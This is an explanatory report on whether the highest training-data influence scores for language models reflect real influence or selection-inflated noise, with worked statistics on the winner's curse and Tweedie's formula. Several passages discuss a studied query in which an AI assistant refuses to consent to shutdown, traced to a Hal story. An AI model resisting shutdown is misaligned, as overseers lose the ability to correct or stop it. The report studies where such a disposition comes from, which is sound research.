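# Do the highest training-document influence scores reflect real influence or selected noise?

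## What is an influence score, and why might the highest ones mislead?

Research on training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. For a language model, those examples are documents, usually many millions of them. An influence score estimates how much one document raised or lowered the probability of a particular output. A query is the prompt and output, or set of such pairs, whose origins a researcher wants to trace.

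In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used as one query a conversation in which an AI assistant, told that an experiment was over, refused to consent to being shut down. They scored passages of training text by how much each had made that reply more likely. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the top passage came from a story in which a computer named Hal is lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. Whether this shows that the assistant got its reply from science fiction depends on what the scores measure and on what goes wrong when people read only the top of a very long list.

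### Leaving one document out

Behind the score is a counterfactual. Train the model on everything, train it again without document $d$, and compare the probability that each model gives to the output. The difference is the leave-one-out effect:

$$\text{effect}(d) = \log p_{\text{all}}(\text{output}) - \log p_{\text{without } d}(\text{output})$$

In this report, a positive effect means that the document raised the output's log-probability. An effect of 0.1 makes the output about 10% more probable, and an effect of 1 multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Many papers instead report effects on the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as probability rises, so their signs are reversed.

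Measuring the effect directly is simple but takes an impractical amount of computation. In one check, *LoRIF* (2026) measured the leave-one-out effects of just 50 examples on GPT2-small, a tiny model by present standards. It repeated the measurement with 50 random seeds to average out chance. Each seed required one model trained on the full dataset and 50 models each trained with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

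Influence functions avoid the retraining. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into modern machine learning. Instead of deleting a document, one imagines turning its weight in training down very slightly, works out by calculus how the final parameters would shift, and extrapolates that shift to full deletion. With $N$ training documents, the result is

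$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\; g_{\text{query}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_d$$

The rightmost term, the document gradient $g_d$, is the direction in which the parameters would move to make the document more probable. Its length, the gradient norm, is larger when a small move has a large effect, as is often the case for text the model still predicts badly. A long gradient pushes the document's score further from zero, up or down, for every query, related or not. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) divides out the length so that outliers with huge gradients don't dominate its rankings.

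The matrix $H$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the average loss over the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the document's push in directions where that loss rises steeply and enlarges it where the loss rises slowly. The query gradient $g_{\text{query}}$ is the direction that would make the output more probable, and the product measures how far the corrected push goes in that direction.

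A toy model with two parameters shows how strongly the middle factor can affect the score. If both gradients are (1, 1) and the curvature is 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, the score before the division by $N$ is 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1. Nearly all of it comes from the second parameter, which the other documents constrain less. Estimating that parameter's curvature as 0.05 instead of its true value of 0.1 would roughly double the score.

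Koh and Liang checked that these factors matter on a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the curvature, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7. When they included it, many of those images turned out to hurt.

### Ranking millions of documents

Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a large model, because it requires inverting the curvature matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For 52 billion parameters, that is almost 3 × 10²¹ entries. Earlier work approximated the result with iterative solvers, which can need thousands of steps and must restart for each query. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats the layers as independent, so the matrix reduces to one block per layer. It builds each block from two much smaller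 matrices, one describing the signals that enter the layer and one describing the gradients at its output. It then keeps the directions given by those two matrices but re-estimates the curvature along each one. A researcher fits this approximation once per model and reuses it for every query.

Each document also needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for an entire training corpus takes about as much computation as training the model did. Grosse and colleagues therefore reused each document's gradient for many queries and scanned only a sample, at least ten million passages of 512 tokens (word fragments) for most of their analyses. Such a scan gives each passage a score. Researchers sort the scores and read the top ten or twenty passages, or fit a curve to the top few hundred scores. The 500 highest scores in a scan of five million passages represent one passage in ten thousand, so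 nearly all claims about the scores concern a tiny and extremely unrepresentative fraction of them.

### What goes into a score

Training is partly random. The parameters start from random values and the documents arrive in random order, so the same data can yield different models. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, accordingly treat the leave-one-out effect itself as a random quantity, along with every estimate of it. The obvious way to get back to a single number is to average the effect over many training runs, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call the mean influence. If that average is the true effect, any score splits into three parts:

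$$\text{score} = \text{true effect} + \text{run noise} + \text{systematic error}$$

Run noise is the part of a score that changes from one training run to the next and averages out to zero. In *f-INE* (2025), scores from three widely used methods varied considerably when only the order of the data changed. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, add that even the limits of floating-point arithmetic contribute. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write both an attribution method's prediction and a retrained model's output as an expected value plus zero-mean noise. Averaging over ten independent runs divides the variance of this noise by ten.

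Systematic error is the gap between the average score and the true effect, and averaging more runs doesn't shrink it. The influence function assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, but both assumptions usually fail for neural networks. Researchers add more error when they approximate the inverse of the curvature and when they use damping, a constant added to the curvature to keep that inverse from becoming extremely large. The method also extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in a document's weight to its full removal, though the real response may curve. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the discrepancy into five terms along these lines. They object to calling the largest terms errors because, in their view, influence functions give a good answer to a somewhat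 different question. That's a fair defence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what removing the document would do.

Another possible objection to averaging is that someone investigating a finished model cares about that model, not an average over models that nobody trained. Nguyen and colleagues mention holding the existing model fixed instead, but they don't do this in their study. Even with the existing model fixed, chance would still affect the comparison, because the model without the document is hypothetical and could have come out in many ways.

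### The winner's curse

If you toss ten fair coins a hundred times each and keep the one with the most heads, it will show about 58 heads on average, and one time in four it will show 60 or more. If you toss that coin another hundred times, you should expect 50. Even though the tosses were fair and counted correctly, the first count is inflated because you used the same tosses both to choose the coin and to measure it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) write in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the observed performance of the winner "is biased upwards".

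Documents do differ in their true effects, so a closer analogy is nine fair coins and one that lands heads 55% of the time. The biased coin gets the most heads only about one time in three. Selection can therefore pick the wrong item, which is a separate failure from exaggerating the right one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, points out that a decision-maker's regret depends on which option they chose, not on its estimated value. An engineer who only needs to know which documents to delete could therefore use inflated scores as long as the ranking was sound, but inflated scores would mislead someone whose argument depends on their size.

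Sorting millions of documents by influence score favours those whose scores are inflated by error, which can come from run noise or from systematic error. Run noise changes with each training run, so documents that ranked high by luck tend to drop back when they are scored again on a freshly trained model. Systematic error inflates the scores of the same documents every time, so they keep ranking high however often the scoring is repeated. Agreement between repeated rankings can therefore rule out luck but not systematic error.

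### Large scores, influential documents, concentrated causes

When a few documents score far above the rest, it is easy to confuse three claims: the top scores are large, the top documents are truly influential, and a few documents account for the behaviour.

Anyone with the scores can check whether the top ones are large, because their size is the output of a calculation. Grosse and colleagues checked this and reported a tail close to a power law, in which the share of scores above a value $x$ falls as a fixed power of $x$. Extreme scores are therefore far more common than under a bell curve.

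Retraining the model would show whether the top documents are truly influential. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of deleting examples or giving them more weight. A document can also be influential without being about the behaviour in question. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a high score may come from some other feature the document shares with the query. In their controlled tests on small models, the top-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or grammatical pattern under study.

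Even when every score is exact, a few high-scoring documents may not account for most of a behaviour. Suppose ten documents each raise an output's log-probability by 0.1, while a million others each raise it by 0.00001. Each of the ten has ten thousand times the effect of one of the others. But if the effects add up, the ten contribute 1 in total and the million contribute 10, so the ten supply only about 9% of the total. Grosse and colleagues found a heavy tail in their own results, but still judged that the influence was spread over many passages.

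The effects of removing documents one at a time do not always add up to the effect of removing them together. If a corpus holds twenty copies of one passage, removing one copy may change almost nothing, while removing all twenty changes a great deal. Small leave-one-out effects are therefore weak evidence against a concentrated cause. Sindlinger and colleagues list this failure to capture group effects among the known weaknesses of the leave-one-out target.

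When a developer asks why a model has a particular disposition, such as a reluctance to be shut down, the distinction determines what to do next, but a table of high scores looks much the same in all three of the following cases. If a handful of stories account for the disposition, the developer can remove them, retrain, and expect it to weaken. If it comes from small contributions by a vast number of texts in which people and characters want to go on living, removing the top twenty texts will achieve very little, and the developer would have to change the training data much more broadly or work on the disposition in later training. If the top twenty are there mostly through error, removing them will miss the cause, and the list will have given a false picture of what the model learned from.

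## What did studies of large language models find among the top scores?

The heavy-tail finding for large language models originated with Grosse and colleagues. They could scan only a sample of the corpus, so they fitted curves to the top scores to estimate how many randomly drawn passages would include enough highly influential ones. They compared random scanning with a keyword filter that preselects passages sharing distinctive words with the query. For most queries, the fitted curves implied that about five million random passages would include ten with scores as high as the filter's top ten.

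### The shape of the tail

The plotted fits use the model with 52 billion parameters and the top 500 scores from a scan of just over five million passages. Grosse and colleagues compared a power law with six other distributions, including the exponential, the Weibull and the Gumbel, and the power law fitted best for most queries. They did not test the log-normal, a common alternative that can look almost the same as a power law over a limited range. A goodness-of-fit test on eight queries rejected the power law for two of them, and the result for a third was exactly at the rejection threshold. A power law therefore roughly describes most of these tails, but not all of them.

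How heavy the tails are is harder to read off, because the paper uses two conventions for the exponent α. In its printed formula, α governs the share of scores above a value $x$:

$$\text{share above } x = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the tail begins. Under this formula the standard deviation is infinite only if α is 2 or less. But the paper also states that the $n$th moment (the average of the scores' $n$th powers) is infinite when α is below $n + 1$, which would make the standard deviation infinite for any α below 3. That rule is correct if α is the exponent of the density (how thickly scores are packed around $x$), because the density falls one power faster than the share of scores above $x$.

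The three heaviest tails named in the paper have α = 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57. All three have an infinite standard deviation under the density convention and a finite one under the printed formula. The density convention is probably the intended one, since the paper requires α to exceed 1, which is necessary for a density but not for the printed formula. For the shutdown query, with α = 2.28, the fitted curve puts the top score at about 15 times the 500th under the printed formula and about 130 times under the density convention. The query with α = 2.57 is one of the two for which the test rejected a power law, so its infinite standard deviation belongs to a curve that doesn't fit.

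### Why the authors still saw many causes

In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Bell-curve noise would give only 4% to 7%. But the influence is still spread over many passages, since the top 1% of a five-million-passage scan is 50,000 passages.

Grosse and colleagues based their conclusion more on the absolute size of the scores. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a passage above 1. They compared these scores with the information content of the output, which is its negative log-probability, measured in nats. The assistant's refusal to be shut down is nearly 60 words long. Even if the model had given each word a probability of one half, the reply would contain about 40 nats, and a passage scoring 0.1 would account for about 1/400 of that. They concluded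 that the model had learned these outputs from the combined contributions of many passages.

If the winner's curse inflated the top scores, the true effects are even smaller, which strengthens the case for many small causes. That case would be weaker if the method understated every score or if the scan missed influential passages. The authors thought it likely that their partial scan had missed some passages more influential than the ones they show.

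Scores above 1 did occur elsewhere in their results. For a word problem about selling hair clips, a passage scored 1.089 on the smallest model, which has 810 million parameters. The top five passages there repeat stray tokens such as "rlca" and "add". On the largest model, the passage shown for the same query works through a trigonometry problem, but it scored only 0.083. The pattern was the same for a query about trading helpfulness against harmlessness. On the smallest model, a passage that only shares the phrase "race to the bottom" with the output scored 0.681, while on the largest, a passage on designing objectives for AI agents scored 0.126. Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, but a high score clearly didn't guarantee a sensible match.

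### What the authors doubted

Grosse and colleagues called the share of positive influence a very crude measure, and suspected that it understates how concentrated the influence is. For example, the top 1% of passages might contribute 30 units of influence, while the rest contribute 70 positive units and 65 negative units, mostly at random. Counting only positive scores gives the top 1% a share of 30 out of 100. But most of the other passages' influence cancels out, so the top 1% would supply 30 of the net total of 35. They knew of no good way to correct for this.

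That argument assumes that the cancelling happens among ordinary passages, not at the extremes. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) found that the most negative scores were concentrated in much the same way as the most positive ones. If the most negative 1% in the example contributed 28 of the 65 downward units, the two extremes would together supply 2 of the 35 net units. The positive share alone can't distinguish these cases, so it is weak evidence for concentration in either direction.

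Grosse and colleagues also split passages' scores among their tokens, and noticed that passages with nearly all their influence in a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. They marked a passage as spurious when a measure of this sparsity exceeded two thirds. The measure is 1 if one token carries all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do, so the rule mainly catches passages whose influence rests on one or two tokens. Grosse and colleagues left open whether such passages reflect an error in the method or a real effect. They used the rule to choose which passages to display and don't mention applying it before fitting the power laws, so some of the scores that make the tail heavy may belong to passages they would have marked as spurious.

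### A page about lunar eclipses

Ruis and colleagues repeated the exercise on two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored the same five million documents for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, linear equations and the slope of a line through two points. To compare outputs of different lengths, they divided each score by the output's information content.

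They again found power laws at the top, this time by plotting score against rank for the top 500 documents, with both axes logarithmic, and fitting a straight line. The averages were:

| Question type | 7B, answered correctly | 7B, answered wrongly | 35B, answered correctly | 35B, answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| Factual | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.34 |

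A slope of −0.36 means that the top document scores about nine times as high as the 500th. On the 35B model, the reasoning slopes were steeper than the factual ones, so the top documents accounted for a larger share of the positive influence in reasoning. The researchers had thought the opposite more intuitive, because recalling a fact might seem to depend on a few documents that state it.

They then looked at the 35B query with the steepest slope, −0.45. The task was to find the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), and the most influential document was a web page about a lunar eclipse seen from Rawaki, in the Phoenix Islands, in 1946. No other query had an unrelated document in first place. They did find seemingly irrelevant documents elsewhere in the 35B rankings, which they connected with earlier findings about documents with large gradient norms.

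Ruis and colleagues therefore conceded that noise might have produced the steeper slopes. They doubted that it could easily explain the gap between question types, because "one would expect noise to show up equally everywhere". But their own results count against that expectation. They saw more irrelevant documents in the 35B rankings than in the 7B rankings. The gap between question types was also clearer on the 35B model, and on the 7B model it disappeared when they compared all reasoning queries with all factual ones.

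Some questions also share more of their scoring errors than others. For the 35B model, two slope questions that differed only in their numbers had scores that correlated at 0.89 across the five million documents. If a document's score is badly wrong for one such question, it is probably wrong for many of the others too. The scores for most factual questions were nearly uncorrelated. A shared error could therefore steepen the slopes for a group of reasoning questions without affecting the factual ones. The significance test behind the comparison treated the questions as independent, so it overstated the evidence they provide.

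This doesn't show that noise caused the gap, and the eclipse page can't have caused it alone. In a straight-line fit over 500 ranks, multiplying the top score by ten steepens the slope by only about 0.025. The eclipse query's slope was 0.07 to 0.09 steeper than that of the average reasoning query on the same model, so for noise to explain the gap, errors would have to affect much of the query's top 500. One check would be to refit the slopes after dividing out the gradient norms. The researchers did divide by the gradient norm before reading the top documents, to filter out some noise, but they describe that step only for the reading, not for the slopes.

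### The same questions on two models

Both models were trained on the same data, and 36 prompts appeared in both query sets. For each of these prompts, Ruis and colleagues correlated the two models' scores over all five million documents. The average correlation was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a prompt about the capital of Belgium, to which both models gave exactly the same answer.

The paper interprets this to mean that the larger model relies on very different documents, in line with Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. But the correlation would also be near zero if the scores were mostly noise. Scores for similar questions on one model correlate strongly, but this doesn't rule out noise, because the scores are computed from the same document gradients and share any errors in them. Comparing two separately trained models of the same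 size would better distinguish the two explanations, because the models would differ only by chance.

There is some evidence that the top lists contain more than noise, although the 7B and 35B models' scores as a whole barely agree. For the 20 slope questions, the top 100s contained at most 20 different documents that gave the formula for a slope or implemented it in code. Eighteen of these appeared for the 7B model and eight for the 35B model, so at least six appeared for both. Each model's 20 lists of 100 can cover at most 2,000 of the five million documents, so even one such document in common would be surprising if the two models' lists were unrelated.

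### Later studies

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) also found a heavy tail, but they scored training samples for their effect on an induction head, a component that helps a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. They used four small models from the open Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each model, they scored every sample from the period in which the head formed, around a million in all. The scores followed a power law with an exponent close to 3, and the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the positive influence.

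Chen and colleagues at first took the heavy tail as a sign that a sparse subset of the data drives the head's formation. But the head kept developing when they randomly masked 95% of the samples in a training window, which would also remove most of the high-scoring ones. They concluded that the head forms through steady accumulation, and that high-scoring samples mainly change how fast it forms. Grosse and colleagues also found that scores were heavy-tailed but influence was spread over many training examples.

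*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) compared influence rankings with a standard keyword-matching score on six language models and found some agreement in the top ranks. The keyword score uses no gradients, so random variation between runs can't easily produce such agreement, but a systematic error that favours shared wording could.

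In Sindlinger and colleagues' scan of five million sentences, the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property under study reached 86% for one grammatical pattern but never exceeded 35% for facts. Their correction for gradient norm also seems to have introduced an artefact. For factual questions put to their Wikipedia-trained model, 22% of the top-ten sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute these fragments to the correction, which gives a single name more weight when the text around it is very short.

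None of these later studies measured the error in the highest individual scores from a large corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues trained and scored with a single random seed because of the cost, and list this as a limitation. Chen and colleagues came closer, reporting that their top rankings overlapped strongly across seeds. But they present this as a check on randomness in the attribution procedure and don't describe retraining the model for it. Overlap between rankings also doesn't show how much the scores changed.

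*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) reports the standard deviation of influence scores across ten retrieved documents for each test question, which doesn't measure the uncertainty of any one score. The study scored only retrieved documents, so a document like the eclipse page would probably never have been ranked.

Two studies used repeated training runs, but neither looked far enough into the tail. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each example moved a model towards its final parameters. It used runs with different starting values and data orders to confirm which kinds of text mattered at each stage of training. Its main analysis of the score distribution drew 1,000 examples from each stage, but the power-law tail that Grosse and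 colleagues fitted contains only one passage in 10,000, so most of these samples would include no example that extreme. *f-INE* tested whether influence scores could find biased instructions planted in a fine-tuning dataset, and plotted the variation over three training runs. The top 20% of its ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions about Joe Biden, against 44% for a rival method, but that slice is 2,000 times as broad as the tail Grosse and colleagues fitted.

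## How much does picking the highest scores inflate them?

The inflation depends mainly on how much the top scores exceed the error in a typical score. Nobody can quantify the inflation in a real ranking without measuring that error. But statisticians have worked out how large the inflation is under various assumptions, and under some it is surprisingly small.

### From oil leases to gene variants

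Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first described the winner's curse in 1971. Capen told the magazine AAPG Explorer that the company became interested in the early 1960s, when it won almost everything it bid for at a sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico and was then short of money for a couple of years. Every bidder estimates a tract's value with some error, and the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win. *On Competitive Bidding* modeled the engineers' idea mathematically and confirmed that a company's estimates can be right on average for all tracts and still be too high for the tracts it wins. Atlantic Richfield responded by bidding only about 30% of what it thought a tract was worth, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

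*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reviews the results of such sales. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases found that 62% were dry and that the average lease lost money. Another analysis of the same sales used different assumptions and found a profit, but estimated that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

An influence ranking has one estimate for each of many documents, whereas an auction compares many estimates of one tract. The ranking is therefore more like a genome-wide study, where researchers test up to about a million gene variants for links with a disease or trait. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) reports that variants generally show weaker effects in a follow-up study than in the study that discovered them. One geneticist cited in the paper blamed this for failed replications,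 because researchers had used the inflated first estimates to decide how many people the follow-up needed.

### The highest of five million zeros

Suppose that none of five million documents has any effect on an output, and that their scores are independent noise from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The average score will be close to zero, but the highest will be about 5.2$s$. On this curve, one value in five million exceeds 5.07$s$, and the highest of five million scores is slightly above that on average. In about 95% of such lists, the top score would be between 4.8$s$ and 5.7$s$.

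According to Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, when all candidates are equally good, the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by $s$ times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. This maximum grows very slowly, from 1.5 for ten documents to 3.2 for a thousand, 5.2 for five million and 6.0 for 500 million, so the exact number of documents hardly matters once a scan covers millions.

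The size of $s$ matters much more. Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare. If $s$ were 0.02, noise alone would put the highest of five million scores at about 0.1.

How steeply the scores fall down the ranking helps show whether they are only noise. If every score were bell-curve noise of the same size, the 500th score would be about 3.7$s$ and the top score only 1.4 times as high. The slopes that Ruis and colleagues fitted imply a ratio of about nine, so such noise can't have produced their rankings by itself, though noise that is much larger for some documents than for others might have.

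### Reliability

Now let the documents differ in their true effects. In the simplest case, the true effects also follow a bell curve centred on zero, with variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is independent of them. The expected true effect of a document with a given score is

$$E[\text{true effect} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

The fraction is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between documents. If real differences and noise contribute equally, the reliability is 0.5, and a document's expected true effect is half its score. The highest of five million scores would be about 7.3$s$, with an expected true effect of about 3.7$s$.

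With a reliability of 0.9, the highest score would be about 16.4$s$, and only 1.6$s$ of that would be inflation. This is less inflation than when no document had an effect, because the top-scoring document now ranks first mostly due to its large true effect.

This rule shrinks every score by the same proportion, which is right only if the true effects follow a bell curve. The studies of language models reported a distribution closer to a power law, which requires a very different correction.

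### Tweedie's formula

Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined a correction that works for any distribution of true effects, as long as the noise follows a bell curve of known size. The statistician Herbert Robbins first reported the formula in 1956. If $f(x)$ is the density of the observed scores, then

$$E[\text{true effect} \mid \text{score} = x] = x + s^2 \, \frac{d}{dx} \log f(x)$$

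The derivation is short. Let $g(t)$ be the unknown density of true effects and $\varphi_s$ the bell curve of the noise. The density of scores is the two blended together:

$$f(x) = \int g(t)\, \varphi_s(x - t)\, dt$$

Differentiating the bell curve with respect to $x$ multiplies it by $-(x-t)/s^2$. Dividing the result by $f(x)$ turns the integral into an average over the true effects that could lie behind a score of $x$:

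$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)} = -\,\frac{x - E[t \mid x]}{s^2}$$

Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula, which does not contain the unknown density $g$, so a researcher needs only the noise variance and the slope of the log density of the scores. For pure noise, that slope is $-x/s^2$, and the formula correctly gives an expected effect of zero. For true effects that follow a bell curve, it gives the reliability rule.

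For scores whose density falls as $x^{-4}$, the slope of the log density is $-4/x$, so the correction is $4s^2/x$. A score of 3$s$ loses 1.33$s$, or 44%. A score of 5$s$ loses 16%, and a score of 10$s$ loses 4%. An exponent of 4 is realistic because the average slope of −0.36 that Ruis and colleagues fitted to reasoning questions corresponds to a density exponent of about 3.8.

The correction fades at higher scores because the true effects that could have produced a given score become closer to equally common. A document that scores 3$s$ might have a true effect of 2$s$ that noise raised, or one of 4$s$ that noise lowered. If true effects follow the same power law, effects of 2$s$ are 16 times as common as effects of 4$s$, so noise is much more likely to have raised the score than lowered it. For a document that scores 10$s$, the comparison is between 9$s$ and 11$s$, and effects of 9$s$ are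 only about 2.2 times as common.

A genuine power law that extends far above the noise is therefore barely inflated at its top. This could mean that the winner's curse has little effect on the top of the published rankings. If every document's score had the same bell-curve noise, that noise alone would put the 500th of five million scores at about 3.7$s$. A top score nine times the 500th would then be at least 33$s$, where the correction is well under 1%.

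That result assumes that the noise in every document's score has the same, known size. The correction grows with the square of $s$, so if the noise in one document's score is twice as large as assumed, an apparent 10$s$ is really 5$s$ and the correction rises from 4% to 16%. A researcher can't determine $s$ from a power law fitted to the scores and has to measure it separately.

The slope of the log density is also hard to estimate at the extreme top, where there are few scores. Forde and colleagues note that, for this reason, other corrections can outperform a method based on Tweedie's formula for the largest genetic effects. Fitting a power law gives a slope there, but this assumes that the power law still holds for the last few points.

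### A thousand real documents among five million

The top of a ranking looks very different when the real effects are modest and rare. Suppose 1,000 documents each have a true effect of 3$s$, five million others have none, and every score has bell-curve noise of size $s$. A researcher keeps the 500 highest scores.

The 500th score is about 3.85$s$. A document with no effect has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of scoring above that from noise alone, so about 301 of the five million such documents do. A document with a real effect scores that high if its noise is above 0.85$s$, which happens about one time in five, or for 199 of the 1,000. So about 40% of the top 500 documents have a real effect.

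The 199 real documents have an average score of 4.40$s$, for a total of about 876$s$. The other 301 average 4.08$s$ and add about 1,229$s$. The scores in the top 500 thus sum to about 2,105$s$, but the true effects behind them sum to only 199 × 3$s$, or 597$s$. Adding up the scores overstates the influence of this list about 3.5 times. Higher cut-offs give better lists, as these calculations for the same example show:

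| Part of the ranking | Lowest score | Share with a real effect | Sum of scores ÷ sum of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 5.3$s$ | 98% | 1.9 |
| Top 100 | 4.4$s$ | 76% | 2.1 |
| Top 500 | 3.85$s$ | 40% | 3.5 |
| Top 5,000 | 3.1$s$ | 9% | 13 |

Someone who read only the first ten documents in this example would find that almost all of them have real influence. They might reasonably conclude that the method works, then fit a curve to the top 500 without realising that most of those documents have no effect.

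The example also shows why a single reliability figure can mislead. Because so few documents have an effect, real differences account for only about 0.2% of the variance in the scores, so the reliability rule would cut a score of 6$s$ to about 0.01$s$. But a document that scores 6$s$ is more than 99% likely to be one of the 1,000, so its expected true effect is almost 3$s$. Tweedie's formula correctly gives 3.0$s$ for a score of 6$s$ and 2.6$s$ for a score of 5$s$, but only 0.8$s$ for a score of 4$s$. The top ten scores can therefore be trustworthy even when the correlation between two complete sets of scores is low.

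The top score in this list would be only about 1.6 times the 500th, so the list is shaped differently from the published ones. To get a ratio of nine, either the true effects or the noise would have to vary much more between documents.

### Inflated sizes and wrong entries

The excess in the top 500 is about 1,508$s$. About 279$s$ of it comes from documents that do have an effect, whose scores are 47% too high on average. The remaining 1,229$s$ comes from the 301 documents that have no effect. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor could correct the total, but it would leave the order unchanged, so those 301 documents would stay on the list. The 801 documents that have an effect but missed the cut would also stay off it, and they hold about four fifths of the true influence.

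Further up the ranking the balance reverses. The top ten contains almost no wrong entries, yet its scores are nearly twice the true effects.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) brought this kind of inflation to the attention of decision analysts, but its illustration understated the problem. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculated how much the highest estimate overstates the true value on average, for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1. When the true values are 1 apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, yet the highest estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, rather than the 0.22 printed in the original paper.

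The misprinted figures are close to those for another quantity, the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. *Valuing Winners* calls this the global winner's curse, and calls the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true value the selective winner's curse. The selective curse is larger by the value lost from picking the wrong option, which is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32 when the true values are 1 apart. A researcher who compares the top score with the largest true effect in the corpus will therefore underestimate how much the score overstates its own document's effect.

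Picking the highest score inflates it more when the pick is wrong. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, model experiments in which a researcher picks the better-scoring of two treatments and then estimates its effect. In that model, if the true values differ by $s$ and each estimate has noise of size $s$, the winner's estimate is about 0.3$s$ too high when the better treatment wins and 0.9$s$ too high when the worse one does. The error is larger in the second case because the worse treatment wins only when noise more than makes up the difference in true values.

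The chance that a high score reflects a real effect also depends on how many other documents were scored. In the five-million example, a document that scores 4$s$ has about a 27% chance of having a real effect. If the same 1,000 documents with real effects were mixed with only 49,000 others, the chance would be about 97%. In genetics, Forde and colleagues found that some widely used methods tended to perform poorly because they correct each variant separately, using only the fact that its score passed a threshold. Methods that use the whole set of variants did better. A study that keeps only its top 500 influence scores discards information that this kind of correction needs.

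### Selection on systematic error

In all of these calculations, $s$ has to include both the systematic error and the run noise in a score. Arbuzov makes the same point about his formula, which uses the variance of the total error, not just the part that changes from one judgment to the next. Errors that raise every candidate's score by the same amount don't affect the ranking.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) showed how large the effect of systematic error can be in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where a model predicts they will find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance, yet the standard evaluation method produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that those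 gains were false, and one of the research teams has since found gains using a method that avoids the problem.

A common defence is to choose the assignments with one half of the data and evaluate them with the other. This removes inflation due to chance, because the second half has different random errors. But Bastani and colleagues showed that it can fail when the models fitted to both halves are wrong in the same direction. They traced such shared errors to models that were too simple for the data and to regularisation, which pulls estimates towards zero to keep a model from fitting noise. In influence functions, shared errors may come from the damping constant and the approximated curvature, which a researcher usually keeps the same from run to run.

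Averaging scores over training runs can make the inflation harder to detect. Suppose again that none of five million documents has an effect, but that each score contains run noise of size $s$ and an independent systematic error of the same size, both following bell curves. With one run, the top score is about 7.3$s$. Averaging ten runs cuts the run noise to 0.32$s$ but doesn't reduce the systematic error, so the top score is still about 5.4$s$. A researcher who measured only the variation between runs would find the top score 17 standard deviations above zero, even though the document has no effect.

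## Can noise alone produce a heavy tail?

Noise can produce a tail as heavy as the reported ones, but only if it is much larger for some documents than for others.

### Noise of the same size in every score

Take again the five million scores that are only bell-curve noise of size $s$, with a top score of about 5.2$s$ and a 500th of about 3.72$s$. On the log-log plots that Ruis and colleagues fitted, the slope between those two points would be

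$$-\frac{\ln(5.2/3.72)}{\ln(500/1)} = -\frac{0.335}{6.21} \approx -0.05$$

The curve's slope reaches about −0.07 near rank 500, and a straight line fitted through all 500 points has a slope of about −0.06. Ruis and colleagues reported average slopes from −0.32 to −0.38, around six times as steep.

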